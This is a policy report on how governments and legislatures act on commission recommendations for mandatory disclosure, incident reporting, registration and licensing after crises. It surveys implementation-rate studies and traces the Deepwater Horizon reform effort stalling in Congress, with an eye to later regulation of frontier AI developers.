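# How Legislatures Respond When Experts Recommend Mandatory Disclosure and Licensing After a Crisis, and What the Record Means for Frontier AI Developers

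## Commissions, disclosure and licensing: what is recommended and who decides

A commission is a temporary body that a government or legislature appoints to investigate a matter and give advice. Governments often appoint one after an industrial disaster, a financial collapse or a scandal. Its report usually ends with recommendations, some of which call for new duties on companies to publish information, report accidents, register or hold a licence. A commission cannot make law, so ministers, agencies and legislators decide which recommendations to carry out. The term here covers royal commissions and statutory inquiries in Britain and other countries with Westminster-style parliaments, and presidential and congressional commissions in the United States. The political scientist Jordan Tama separates crisis commissions, which respond to a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which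 a government sets up without a crisis to advance a policy goal.

Experts have now recommended versions of the same duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. State legislatures and Congress have to decide which of those duties to enact.

### Who appoints a commission

In the United States, either the president or Congress can create a commission. French (1974), in *Creation of Presidential Commissions*, advised the White House counsel that presidents mostly do so by executive order or simple announcement. They rely either on a specific statute or on their general authority to execute the laws. Two weeks after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, President Jimmy Carter signed Executive Order 12130, creating a commission of up to twelve people from outside the executive branch's full-time staff and giving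 them six months to report.

Congress normally creates its commissions by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts more than 170 since 1989. It includes only temporary bodies that Congress established, that are purely advisory or commemorative, that report to Congress, and that have at least some members appointed by members of Congress. Some of these bodies planned anniversaries, so the number that investigated anything is smaller. The count excludes permanent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which are called commissions but make binding rules.

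In Westminster systems the executive appoints inquiries. Under the UK Parliament's *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister may set up an inquiry where events have caused, or could cause, public concern. The minister picks the chair and writes the terms of reference, which set what the inquiry covers and whether it must make recommendations. The minister can also suspend the inquiry or end it early, but must consult the chair first and give Parliament the reasons as soon as is reasonably practicable afterwards. No minister has ever ended one early, according to *Public inquiries*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Judges or former judges have chaired 64% of British inquiries launched since 1990.

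In Australia and Canada, the government also decides whether to set up a commission, though the procedures differ. Australia's Governor-General establishes a royal commission on the government's advice, using letters patent, a formal document that names the commissioners and sets their task. In Canada, Cabinet sets up commissions of inquiry.

### What a commission can and cannot do

A commission's most important power is to compel evidence. The chair of a British statutory inquiry can order anyone to testify or hand over documents, and refusing without reasonable excuse is an offence that can carry a prison sentence. British ministers can also set up non-statutory inquiries, which lack this power, and convert them into statutory ones later if witnesses hold back or the matter grows, as they did with the inquiry into the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software.

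American commissions usually start without subpoena power, the legal authority to compel testimony or the production of documents. The Congressional Research Service, in *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022), found only twelve congressional commissions since 1989 that had it. Some legislators have worried that unelected commissioners would misuse the power. President Carter's Three Mile Island commission waited six weeks for Congress to grant it in *Public Law 96-12* (1979), which also let the commission order an inspection of the plant.

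Subpoena power matters most when companies hold the evidence. According to a survey of six congressional commissions, which Wright introduced for the website Just Security, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission subpoenaed the credit-rating firm Moody's. The commission's chairman said Moody's began producing documents only after the subpoena. The commission on the September 11 attacks issued just three subpoenas, all to government bodies, but its leaders later argued that the threat of a subpoena had itself been crucial.

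No commission of this type can punish anyone or order a company to change its practices. British law bars an inquiry from ruling on civil or criminal liability, and the inquiry's recommendations are not binding. Ireton (2025), in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*, explains that the recommendations are deliberately non-binding because elected officials, unlike an inquiry chair, answer to the public for policy and have to weigh a proposal's cost and practicality against everything else they want to do. British law also does not require the government to reply to a report.

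The same is true in the United States, where critics have a less flattering explanation for why legislators like the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service summarises their view that a commission lets Congress take credit for addressing a controversy without taking a position on it, and that members can embrace the report if it proves popular and blame the commissioners if it does not. Both explanations can be true. A body that only advises is useful both to a government that wants expert help and to one that wants delay, and the appointment alone seldom shows which the government wants.

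### Legislative investigations and standing investigators

A legislature can also investigate a crisis itself. Committees of the US Congress can issue subpoenas and hold people in contempt, and their members can then draft and vote on a bill. A commission adds time, specialist knowledge and some distance from party politics, but it cannot vote on legislation. British select committees have weaker investigative powers than congressional committees. They can call witnesses, but the Institute for Government's *European Parliamentary Committees of Inquiry* notes that a witness who stays away faces no legal or financial penalty. In France, a witness who ignores a parliamentary inquiry risks a fine or prison.

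Permanent accident investigation bodies do not need to be appointed after each event. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical accidents and writes reports on their causes, and the National Transportation Safety Board does the same for aviation and other transport. These bodies build up expertise from one accident to the next, whereas a commission's staff disperse when it disbands. However, a commission can investigate more widely, including how regulators acted and whether the law was adequate, if its terms of reference allow.

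Some commissions work much like permanent investigative agencies. Congress asked the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the 2008 crisis but did not ask it to recommend policy, and the commission compared itself to the National Transportation Safety Board. Its report came out in 2011, after Congress had passed its main response, the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010.

### Four measures, from least to most state power

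When commissions recommend new duties for companies, four measures recur. Suppose a company plans to build a pesticide plant on the edge of a town and store forty tonnes of a toxic gas there.

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to the public or to a regulator. A chemical company, for example, might have to publish its emergency plan and a yearly list of the chemicals on site, with quantities. Officials could fine it for a false or missing list, but the disclosure law would not let them object to the amounts stored. Any pressure to store less would have to come from neighbours, insurers or investors, or from a regulator using some other law.

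Incident reporting is a legal duty to tell an authority about specified events within a set time. It lets the state learn about failures it might otherwise miss, but only after they have happened. The United States already has such a rule for chemical releases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the owner or operator must report a release to the Chemical Safety Board within eight hours if it kills or seriously injures someone or does at least $1,000,000 of property damage. A company that has already reported to the National Response Center, the federal contact point for spills, can send the board that report's identification number instead. A leak that hurt nobody and did $900,000 of damage would not have to be reported under this rule.

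Registration is a duty to give an authority one's name and details, and the authority does not judge fitness before the activity begins. The company would file its address, owners, type of plant and the name of a responsible manager, and could then open. The authority would know that the plant exists and whom to call. It could penalise a company for operating without registering, but it could not reject a complete application because the design looked dangerous.

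Licensing bans an activity for anyone without prior permission, which an authority may refuse, condition or withdraw. The company cannot run the plant until officials have examined the design, the staff and the emergency plan and are satisfied with them. They might refuse a licence, or allow ten tonnes of gas instead of forty, and they could withdraw the licence after a bad leak. Under the other three measures, the company may operate unless somebody finds a legal ground to stop it.

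This order ranks the measures by legal power over the company, which is a poor guide to how much they burden it. A demanding disclosure law could burden a firm more than a licence that officials grant to everyone who pays the fee. The statute's labels are also unreliable, because a registrar who can strike companies off for misconduct has much of a licensing authority's power. The best single test of licensing is whether an official can refuse permission before the activity starts. A licensed plant will often have to disclose and report as well.

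### From report to law

A recommendation that needs legislation follows roughly the same path in both systems, though different people control each step.

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Government says which recommendations it accepts | President, agencies and Congress each decide whether to act |
| Bill | Usually a minister introduces it | A member of Congress introduces it |
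| Committee | Examines the text after a debate on the bill's principle | Can amend the bill or let it die without a vote |
| Votes | Both Houses, though the Commons can usually override the Lords after a delay | Both chambers must pass the same text; ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes |
| Assent | Royal Assent, now a formality | President signs or vetoes; two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto |
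| Rulemaking | Ministers or regulators fill in detail under powers in the act | An agency proposes a rule, takes comments and issues a final version |
| Enforcement | Regulators inspect; courts hear prosecutions and challenges | Much the same, with frequent lawsuits over the rules themselves |

A veto point is a step at which a person or body can stop a proposal. The American process has more of them than the British one. In Britain a government with a secure majority can pass most of what it wants, so a proposal's fate tends to depend on how the government responds to the report and whether it is willing to find parliamentary time.

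Even with government support, the British route can take years. In 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield led to the deaths of 97 people, and their families spent decades contesting official accounts of it. A 2017 report by Bishop James Jones set out 25 "points of learning", including a statutory duty of candour, which would legally require public authorities to be open and truthful with investigations. MPs did not back a bill containing that duty until July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026). Later that year, Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* reported that the bill had reached second reading in the House of Lords but had not received Royal Assent.

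Congress can act quickly. The Senate passed the Three Mile Island subpoena resolution on 17 May 1979, the House passed it on 21 May, and Carter signed it on 23 May. But the resolution only aided an investigation and put no lasting duty on any company. For harder questions, Congress has sometimes bound itself in advance. It sent five rounds of military base closures through commissions under "fast track" rules, which set deadlines, limited amendments and let a simple majority of the Senate reach a final vote. Members could then accept a whole list of closures without having to defend or sacrifice their own district's base individually. Few commissions get this treatment. More often, Congress at most asks for draft legislation, which then follows the same process as any other bill.

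A signed statute may change nothing for a company until an agency writes the rules. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 and directed it in the same statute to set reporting requirements by regulation. The board proposed the eight-hour reporting rule in December 2019 and published the final rule in February 2020, so for nearly thirty years no plant had to meet the reporting requirement the law had called for.

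### Which recommendations need a statute

Many recommendations don't need a bill, because a minister or agency already has the power to act. Ireton divides the changes that follow from accepted recommendations into policy, operational and legislative ones, and only the legislative ones need a bill. Congress sometimes makes this distinction itself, as when it told a commission on the structure of the Air Force to recommend both legislation and administrative action.

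An agency can usually retrain its staff, change its inspection priorities or issue guidance without asking the legislature. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, adopted a commission's proposed reforms after the commission persuaded its leaders. The British government agreed to publish a central record of inquiry recommendations and its responses to them, which the Cabinet Office could do without a new act. But creating a criminal offence or a regulator with powers over private firms normally requires legislation.

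All four measures put duties on private companies, so each needs the authority of a statute, either an existing one that is broad enough or a new one. In the pesticide plant example, if a commission wanted the $1,000,000 damage threshold lowered, the Chemical Safety Board could probably do that through a new rulemaking, since it set the figure by rule. If the commission wanted reports of near misses, the board would probably need new authority from Congress, because its reporting power covers only the accidents it may investigate, which are those involving death, serious injury or substantial damage. Requiring a licence for plants that had never needed one would almost certainly take an act of Congress or of a state legislature.

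Administrative action is quicker than legislation and easier to undo. A new minister can withdraw guidance quickly, while repealing a statute requires passing another bill through both chambers.

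## How often recommendations are carried out, and under what conditions

Estimates of the share of recommendations that governments carry out range from about a third to about 70%, depending largely on which commissions researchers studied and what they counted. Many people in politics would guess lower. Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) quotes Barack Obama mocking a proposed commission on the 2008 financial crisis as "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". It also quotes the legal scholar Mark Fenster, who rated the influence of commissions between marginal and nil.

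### Four attempts to count

Thomas Wolanin published an early systematic count in 1975, after tracing the government's response to 99 American commissions. According to Tama's summary, the executive branch or Congress acted on at least one important recommendation from roughly half of them. This test is lenient because Wolanin counted commissions rather than individual recommendations, so a commission that made forty recommendations would pass if the government acted on a single important one.

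Tama gathered data on all 51 commissions that reported on US national security between 1981 and 2006, and later extended the set to 55 commissions through 2009. For each one, he took the recommendations that got the most attention in its report and checked whether the government had adopted them fully, partly or not at all within two years. In *What Makes Commissions Successful*, Tama and Kirchhoff (2019) gave the results to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an agenda commission, and told its members to expect some government action on about half of their recommendations.

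In Australia, Stark, Punter and Zarrabi tracked all 444 recommendations of six federal inquiries that reported between 2003 and 2015. They looked for documentary evidence on each recommendation, then interviewed people who knew the policy area about what had changed. They mostly sought interviewees outside government, because they thought public servants might overrate their own success. They concluded that governments had not implemented the recommendations extensively. According to Knowt's *Royal Commissions in Australia*, a set of unsigned study notes on their article, governments implemented 201 recommendations at least in part, including 166 in full, and shelved 243.

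Another Australian project covered far more inquiries. To find out what had become of earlier advice, senior staff of the royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions selected recommendations from 67 previous inquiries. The Parenting Research Centre, a non-profit body, rated 288 of them in *Implementation of recommendations arising from previous inquiries* (2015). Its researchers used documents that governments supplied and, where a recommendation called for a change in the law, the legislation itself. They rated a recommendation as partly implemented if a government had significantly modified it or left it incomplete.

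| Study | Recommendations covered | Full | Partial | None | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tama and Kirchhoff, crisis commissions | Most prominent ones, US national security | 56% | 15% | 29% | – |
| Tama and Kirchhoff, agenda commissions | Most prominent ones, US national security | 31% | 17% | 52% | – |
| Stark and colleagues, figures from Knowt | All 444 from six Australian inquiries | 37% | 8% | 55% | – |
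| Parenting Research Centre | 288 selected from 67 Australian inquiries | 48% | 16% | 21% | 14% |

### How the definition changes the rate

Governments fully implemented 166 of the 444 recommendations from the six Australian inquiries, or 37%. Including partial implementation raises the count to 201, or 45%. Both figures give every recommendation equal weight, so they depend heavily on the royal commission on the building industry, which made 212 of the 444. Governments acted on 38% of its recommendations. They acted on all 38 from an inquiry into an outbreak of horse flu, and on all five from one into Australian companies' dealings with the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq. If each inquiry has equal weight, the average rate is about 60%.

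The 45% figure also depends on which inquiries were included. Stark and colleagues dropped a commission that had made no recommendations and, to keep the sample at six, added the horse flu inquiry, which was not legally a royal commission. Without the horse flu inquiry, the figure falls to 40%.

The child abuse figures also depend on how implementation is counted. Including partial implementation raises the rate from 48% to 64%, and excluding recommendations of undetermined status raises it further, to about three-quarters. Governments also told the researchers that 39% of the "not implemented" group, or about 8% of all recommendations, was in progress or under consideration. The Parenting Research Centre classed recommendations still under consideration as undetermined in an interim version of its report, then as "not implemented" in the final version.

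The measured rate of implementation also depends on whether the researcher relies on the government's own account. The Australian government answered 142 of the building commission's recommendations by saying that a forthcoming bill reflected its response, but according to Knowt, only 43 of them reached the statute. After the insurer HIH collapsed, the government referred 29 of a royal commission's 61 recommendations to regulators, private bodies and the states. Its official response listed many of these as both accepted and implemented, although the recipients had no obligation to act. A count based on official responses would have been well above 45%.

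Implementation rates can fall over time. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an American commission on cybersecurity, made 82 original recommendations, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reviews every year. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) put the share that the government had fully implemented at about 35%, down from 48% a year earlier. FDD judged another 34% to be close to implementation and 17% to be on track, so a generous count that includes all three groups would be 86%.

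### Why the counts cannot be pooled

Unlike Wolanin's result, Tama's can be converted into a rate per recommendation, but he looked only at the most prominent recommendations, which are probably the ones commissioners lobby for hardest, and he stopped counting after two years. Stark and colleagues looked at all recommendations and, by Knowt's account, allowed at least five years for governments to act. The child abuse researchers collected their data in late 2013 and early 2014 on inquiries that had reported between 1993 and 2013, so some governments had twenty years to act and others a few months. Their study also covered recommendations that the royal commission's staff had chosen as important, and the researchers could not get a more detailed explanation of the choice.

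The studies also define success differently. Tama counts a recommendation as a success once the government adopts it, even if officials then carry it out badly or hardly at all. He defends this standard in his reply to reviews of his book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*), arguing that commissions usually disband long before implementation and so cannot influence it. The political scientist Amy Zegart required implementation when she studied American intelligence commissions of the 1990s, and found that they had achieved very little. Tama accepts that her stricter standard explains part of the difference between their findings. Zegart's standard seems better for determining whether companies ended up with a new duty.

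None of these studies gives a separate rate for how often disclosure or licensing recommendations were carried out. The national security commissions mostly advised the government about its own agencies. Stark and colleagues report results by inquiry, and the child abuse researchers sorted recommendations by type and subject, using the royal commission's categories.

That last study provides the closest thing to evidence on disclosure and licensing recommendations. More than 70 of its 288 recommendations were to review, amend or create legislation, and the Parenting Research Centre found that recommendations about legislation were the most likely to be only partly implemented or not implemented at all. Since disclosure and licensing duties usually need a statute, this suggests that they do worse than average. However, the subject with the highest rate of full implementation was employment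 screening. Requiring people to pass a check before working with children is similar to licensing, but it applies to individual workers, and their employers have little reason to oppose it. The category is too broad to provide strong evidence.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Most explanations of why some recommendations succeed start from the idea of a policy window, the limited period after an event in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which describes three largely separate streams: the problems that worry officials and the public, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the national mood. A window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics shift. Someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur,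 then has to connect a proposal to the problem before attention fades.

Suppose the pesticide plant in the earlier example leaks and people in the town die. Voters and officials now see chemical storage as a problem. Passing a licensing law then depends on somebody having a workable bill and the governing party being willing to take on the industry. If the bill takes three years to write, voters may be worried about something else by then.

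Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon and harmful events that policymakers and the public learn about at about the same time. This research found that disasters make reform possible but don't guarantee it, and that they have the most effect when the reform was already on the agenda. Both findings matter for commissions, and both come up in Holsti and colleagues.

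The history of the Hart-Rudman Commission fits both. In January 2001 the commission warned that a direct attack on US soil was likely within 25 years, and it proposed a homeland security agency. Tama (2011) recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that the press barely reported it and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the attacks of September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The report was the same before and after the attacks, so its quality cannot explain why Congress acted only afterward. Hart-Rudman was an agenda commission, and Congress created the department within two years of its report, so Tama's 31% adoption rate for such commissions probably reflects, in part, the effect of later crises.

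Financial regulation follows a similar pattern. Skeel (2013) writes that nearly all of America's major federal corporate and financial regulation came after crises and because of them. Romano argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law* that legislators who feel they must act quickly take ready-made proposals from the policy entrepreneurs they give access to, and leave agencies wide discretion over the rest. Two of the paper's examples are the Volcker rule, which stops banks from trading on their own account, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, both from the response to the 2008 crisis. Romano considers this a flaw in such laws and would have them expire unless legislators renew them. A commission that reports late may therefore find that Congress has already chosen somebody else's proposal, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission did.

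### Tama's theory of commission influence

Party conflict, agencies that guard their territory, and the Senate's sixty-vote threshold all obstruct reform in Washington. Tama argues that a commission can overcome these obstacles because its members are usually independent of the president and Congress, well known, and drawn from both parties. If they all agree on a proposal, politicians learn that it is probably sound and fairly safe to support. Politicians who want to act but cannot agree on what to do can then settle on the commission's proposal, which Tama calls a focal point.

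In Tama's account, credibility matters more than expertise. Tama treats the idea that panels with more expertise have more impact as a rival hypothesis, and concludes that a commission's appeal does not usually come from its technical knowledge. The 2019 memo by Tama and Kirchhoff gives expertise more weight, listing it first among the sources of a commission's power and political credibility second.

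Credibility alone is not enough, since plenty of distinguished commissions achieve little. Tama predicts that three conditions make the difference.

Recommendations are more likely to be carried out after a crisis, because a disaster or scandal makes existing policy unpopular and creates demand for an alternative. Without a crisis, the agencies and interest groups that favor existing policy can usually block change. Tama points out that commissions politicians set up to deflect pressure tend to produce more reform than those they set up to change policy.

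**Creation by the executive branch.** A president can appoint a commission faster than Congress can, and its members tend to be less divided, so they are more likely to agree on a report while reform is still politically possible. President George W. Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission to examine the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons nine days after testimony made it politically necessary. Congress took more than a year to create the 9/11 Commission.

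Commissioners with a narrow mandate find it easier to agree unanimously and to campaign for their recommendations, and they have fewer interests to satisfy.

Tama tested these predictions using his two-year adoption rate and a rating of each commission's impact on policy. He asked commissioners, their staff and government officials to rate that impact from one (none) to five (very large), and conducted 209 interviews in all. The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. Tama reports that his statistical tests, which controlled for other characteristics of the commissions, supported all three predictions. In the extended data set, the government fully or partly adopted 71% of key recommendations from crisis commissions and 48% of those from agenda commissions.

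One pair of cases comes close to a controlled comparison. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998, an executive commission, the Crowe Panel, and a congressional commission, the Bremer Commission, both studied terrorism. The Crowe Panel led to large improvements in embassy security, while the Bremer Commission led to no reform.

The interview scores are the weaker of the two measures. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, noted that some commissions' scores rested on as few as two interviews, with a median of six. He also found that the Bremer Commission scored 3.08, above the median score, although the government had adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson thought it had prompted many quiet changes inside the agencies. Johnson had worked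 for Aspin-Brown, so he is not a neutral judge of its record, but the Bremer inconsistency doesn't depend on his opinion. Tama replied that interviews can pick up behind-the-scenes influence that a list of adopted recommendations would miss.

The 9/11 Commission is an exception to two of the three conditions, since Congress created it and its mandate was broad. Tama attributes its success to the scale of the attacks, the unanimity of its members and their long public campaign afterwards. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission in its later stages, told Tama that his commission had made no such push. A commission's own conduct therefore seems to matter a good deal. More than two-thirds of the commissions in Tama's research issued unanimous reports, but only the six Democratic appointees on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission voted for its report, according to the Just Security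 survey.

### Would the reforms have happened anyway?

A crisis creates pressure for reform whether or not anyone appoints a commission, so part of the gap between 71% and 48% may be due to the crisis alone. Commissioners may also recommend what they can see is about to happen, which would raise their adoption rate even if they had no influence. Separating these effects from the influence of the commissions would require comparing crises that had commissions with similar crises that did not, rather than comparing crisis commissions with agenda commissions.

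The aftermath of September 11 allows a rough version of that comparison. Congress passed three major counterterrorism laws, and by Tama's account commissions prompted two of them, the acts that created the Department of Homeland Security and the post of director of national intelligence. The third, the Patriot Act of 2001, gave investigators new powers and passed without a commission's prompting. Proposals for an intelligence director went back to at least 1971, but the attacks alone were not enough to create the post, which still did not exist nearly three years later. When the 9/11 Commission recommended it in July 2004, President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed it, but Congress passed the law that year.

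Tama's fullest example is the Robb-Silberman Commission. President Bush created it largely to protect his re-election campaign, and many commentators expected nothing to come of its report. The commission published the report in March 2005 with 74 proposals. One was that the FBI merge its intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions into a single service. Another was that the Justice Department put its national security work under a new assistant attorney general. The FBI's director opposed the first, and Justice Department officials were split on the second. Bush endorsed both, his homeland security adviser pressed the agencies to comply, and both changes were in place within about a year.

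Officials told Tama that the White House had not been considering changes on this scale before the report, and that they would not have happened without it. A senior FBI official agreed, while acknowledging that the bureau had opposed the reorganisation. That makes the testimony more convincing, because opponents had little reason to exaggerate the commission's influence. Still, the evidence is a handful of recollections about two agencies that answer to the president. Once Bush was persuaded, he could overrule objections, but a president cannot impose a new licensing system on private companies in the same way.

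### National security as a special case

Tama's rates may not apply in other policy areas. He notes that changes to foreign policy or national security institutions do not usually affect most Americans directly, unlike the spending cuts and tax increases proposed by the 2010 commission on the federal debt. Twelve of that commission's 18 members were sitting members of Congress, and only 11 of the 18 supported the final proposals. Tama expected fierce opposition because the subject affected people's standard of living, and there was no sense of crisis to overcome it.

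An agency that dislikes a reorganisation can lobby against it, but companies that dislike new duties can also fund election campaigns or threaten to move their factories. In his reply to reviewers, Tama said he expected commissions on domestic policy, and commissions in other countries, to have a substantial impact after crises too, though his data covered neither.

The Australian inquiries provide a partial check, with mixed results. The horse flu inquiry supports the case for narrow mandates. Its recommendations were specific and modest, and the government carried out all of them after appointing an independent expert to monitor progress. The HIH commission followed a large corporate collapse, and governments acted on 59% of its recommendations, making real changes to how they regulate and audit large companies. The royal commission on a home insulation programme in which workers had died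 had the lowest implementation rate, at 24%. The deaths were in 2009 and 2010 and the commission reported in 2014, so the opportunity for reform may have passed. Knowt records two further explanations that interviewees gave for poor results. No one inside the public service championed the building commission, and changes of leader and government between 2007 and 2019 left several reports without the ministers who had wanted them.

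In the child abuse study, the researchers asked public servants and other people involved in inquiries what helped or hindered implementation. Their answers were mostly about administration: money, staff, leadership, and recommendations that fell outside the government's jurisdiction. Monash Lens' *How royal commissions can have more influence* describes a study of three successful Australian commissions, and credits them with framing the problem well, working with existing campaign groups and writing recommendations that governments could carry out. The advice is plausible, but the study didn't include unsuccessful commissions, which may have done the same things.

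### Oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes

The study closest to the subject of company regulation is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book by scholars led by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener. It contains ten case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan changed regulation after offshore oil disasters, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments made cosmetic changes that hid inaction, while others required more transparency, reorganised their regulators, created stronger incentives or tightened standards.

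*Recalibrating risk* gives no adoption rate and could not have produced one, because its cases are ones in which regulation typically did change. In the concluding chapter, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose these cases to learn how change happens. They are clear that regulation often doesn't change after a crisis, and suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that brought no significant regulatory change. They also cite the American programme against acid rain, which Congress created in 1990, as an example of major regulation without a crisis.

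*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), an earlier presentation of the project, lists conditions that seem to separate significant change from cosmetic change. The first is how much a government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, which agrees with what Birkland and Romano found about ready proposals. The harm also has to be severe, preferably with identifiable villains and victims, and people have to feel that it could happen to them. A nuclear accident abroad may change little at home if officials can argue that their own reactors have a different design. Significant change is also more likely if someone tells a persuasive story about the cause, and if several similar disasters follow one another, since each adds pressure and gives specialists another chance to improve their proposals.

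Balleisen also found that the process often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and rules are hard to write. His examples include the Dodd-Frank Act and Basel III, the international standards for bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis. A researcher using a two-year limit like Tama's would miss reforms that arrive later and would count a statute as a success before agencies had written its rules.

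*Policy Shock* also considers permanent investigators such as the National Transportation Safety Board. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener 2014) lists them alongside temporary commissions among the institutions that could help governments learn from crises. Permanent investigators can start work on the day of an accident, which matters if the window for legislation is short. They may also have many recommendations, made after earlier accidents, that legislators had no interest in at the time.

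## Where recommendations stop in the legislature

A recommendation that needs a statute has to clear every veto point in the legislature, and at most of them it can fail without anyone voting against it. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for example, a presidential commission and the White House both supported reform, but Congress enacted very little of what the commission recommended.

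### The spill and the commission's report

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon rig drilling it exploded, killing eleven workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil before engineers contained it on 15 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress* (2010). The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had conflicting jobs. It leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue, but it also enforced the safety rules on those companies.

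President Obama announced a seven-member commission on 22 May. Because it was a crisis commission created by the executive, it met at least two of Tama's three conditions for influence. The House voted on 23 June to give it subpoena power, but the commission finished its work without that power.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in January 2011 that the disaster had been preventable and that the mistakes of BP and its contractors cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. The commissioners wanted companies to publish detailed reports of offshore accidents and near misses, which no law had required. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which the commissioners took as a sign that companies were underreporting injuries.

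Other proposals were closer to licensing. Before bidding for leases in risky areas, a company would have to show its experience, expertise and financial strength. Before drilling there, it would have to submit a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that its installation is safe enough. The commissioners also asked for an independent safety agency inside the Interior Department, protection for whistleblowers, fees on the industry to pay for its regulators, and a much higher cap on what a company owes for spill damage.

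The Interior Department could do some of this without Congress. The commissioners advised the president or the interior secretary to reorganise the regulator by administrative order as far as possible, then ask Congress to make the changes permanent.

### From sponsor to final vote

A bill needs a member to introduce it, and sponsors are easy to find after a disaster. According to the commissioners, nobody had introduced legislation on the risks of deepwater drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill. By November 2010, members of Congress had introduced more than 150 proposals touching on oil spills. A bill can still stall if its sponsor is in the minority party. Representative Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a drilling safety bill in 2011, after Republicans had taken control of the House. A year later, HuffPost quoted him complaining that Republicans were still blocking reform.

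Next, a committee has to take up the bill, and several may claim jurisdiction over the subject. Ten House committees and eight Senate committees held hearings on the spill. The commissioners complained that neither chamber had a committee responsible for offshore safety separately from the competing goals of production and revenue. In the Senate, the energy committee worked on reorganising the regulator while the environment committee worked on the liability cap, so a comprehensive law required combining the two committees' bills.

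A committee can also stop a bill over an issue unrelated to the bill's purpose. In July 2011 the Senate energy committee met to vote on S. 917, which would have written Interior's reorganisation into law. Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed an amendment giving coastal states a share of offshore revenue. Snow reported in *Senate panel defers vote on sharing offshore revenue with states* that the committee lost its quorum soon afterwards. Landrieu and eight of the ten Republicans had left, according to the Politico story carried in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Oil spill bills fate uncertain after Senate panels adjournment* (2011). The same committee had unanimously approved a similar bill, S. 3516, a year earlier. The 2011 dispute was about oil revenue, and members had not obviously changed their minds about safety.

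Companies can argue against a recommendation at every formal step. An association of shallow-water drillers said the main House bill would make it almost impossible for most of them to operate, according to ENR's *House Approves Oil Spill Response Bill*. When the commission published its report, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, objected that the commission had judged a whole industry by one accident, National Geographic reported.

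Opponents' best argument was cost. Senator Robert Menendez asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, to raise the liability cap from $75 million to $10 billion. Murkowski blocked it in May 2010. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, she argued that only the very largest companies could get insurance or financing against a liability of that size. James Inhofe blocked a second attempt days later on the same grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republican senator blocks higher liability cap on oil spills* (2010). Cost to the taxpayer can also stop a measure. The commissioners tried to avoid this problem by proposing a fee that would make the industry pay for its own regulators, but Congress did not enact that either.

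The House and Senate never came close to agreeing on a bill in 2010. The House passed the CLEAR Act on 30 July by 209 votes to 193. *What will Gulf spill yield in Washington?* (Loy, 2010) reports that the bill would have removed the liability cap, ordered new rules on well design and blowout preventers (the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency), and protected whistleblowers. Companies with poor safety records would have lost access to federal drilling areas for up to seven years (Insurance Journal, 2010). The bill contained several of the changes the commission recommended six months later. The Senate did not take it up, and it died when that Congress ended. In the next Congress, Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, so a bill needed support from both parties to pass both chambers.

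The Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, had his own bill, but it needed 60 votes to advance. He gave up on 3 August, saying he could not find a handful of Republicans to help advance it, according to the Associated Press story in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Senate Dems Give Up on Spill Bill* (2010). Murkowski said instead that Reid's fellow Democrats were deserting him. It is hard to say who was right, because no vote took place. The Republicans' own offshore production and safety bill also fell short of 60 votes in May 2011, according to LegiScan's *US SB953* (2011).

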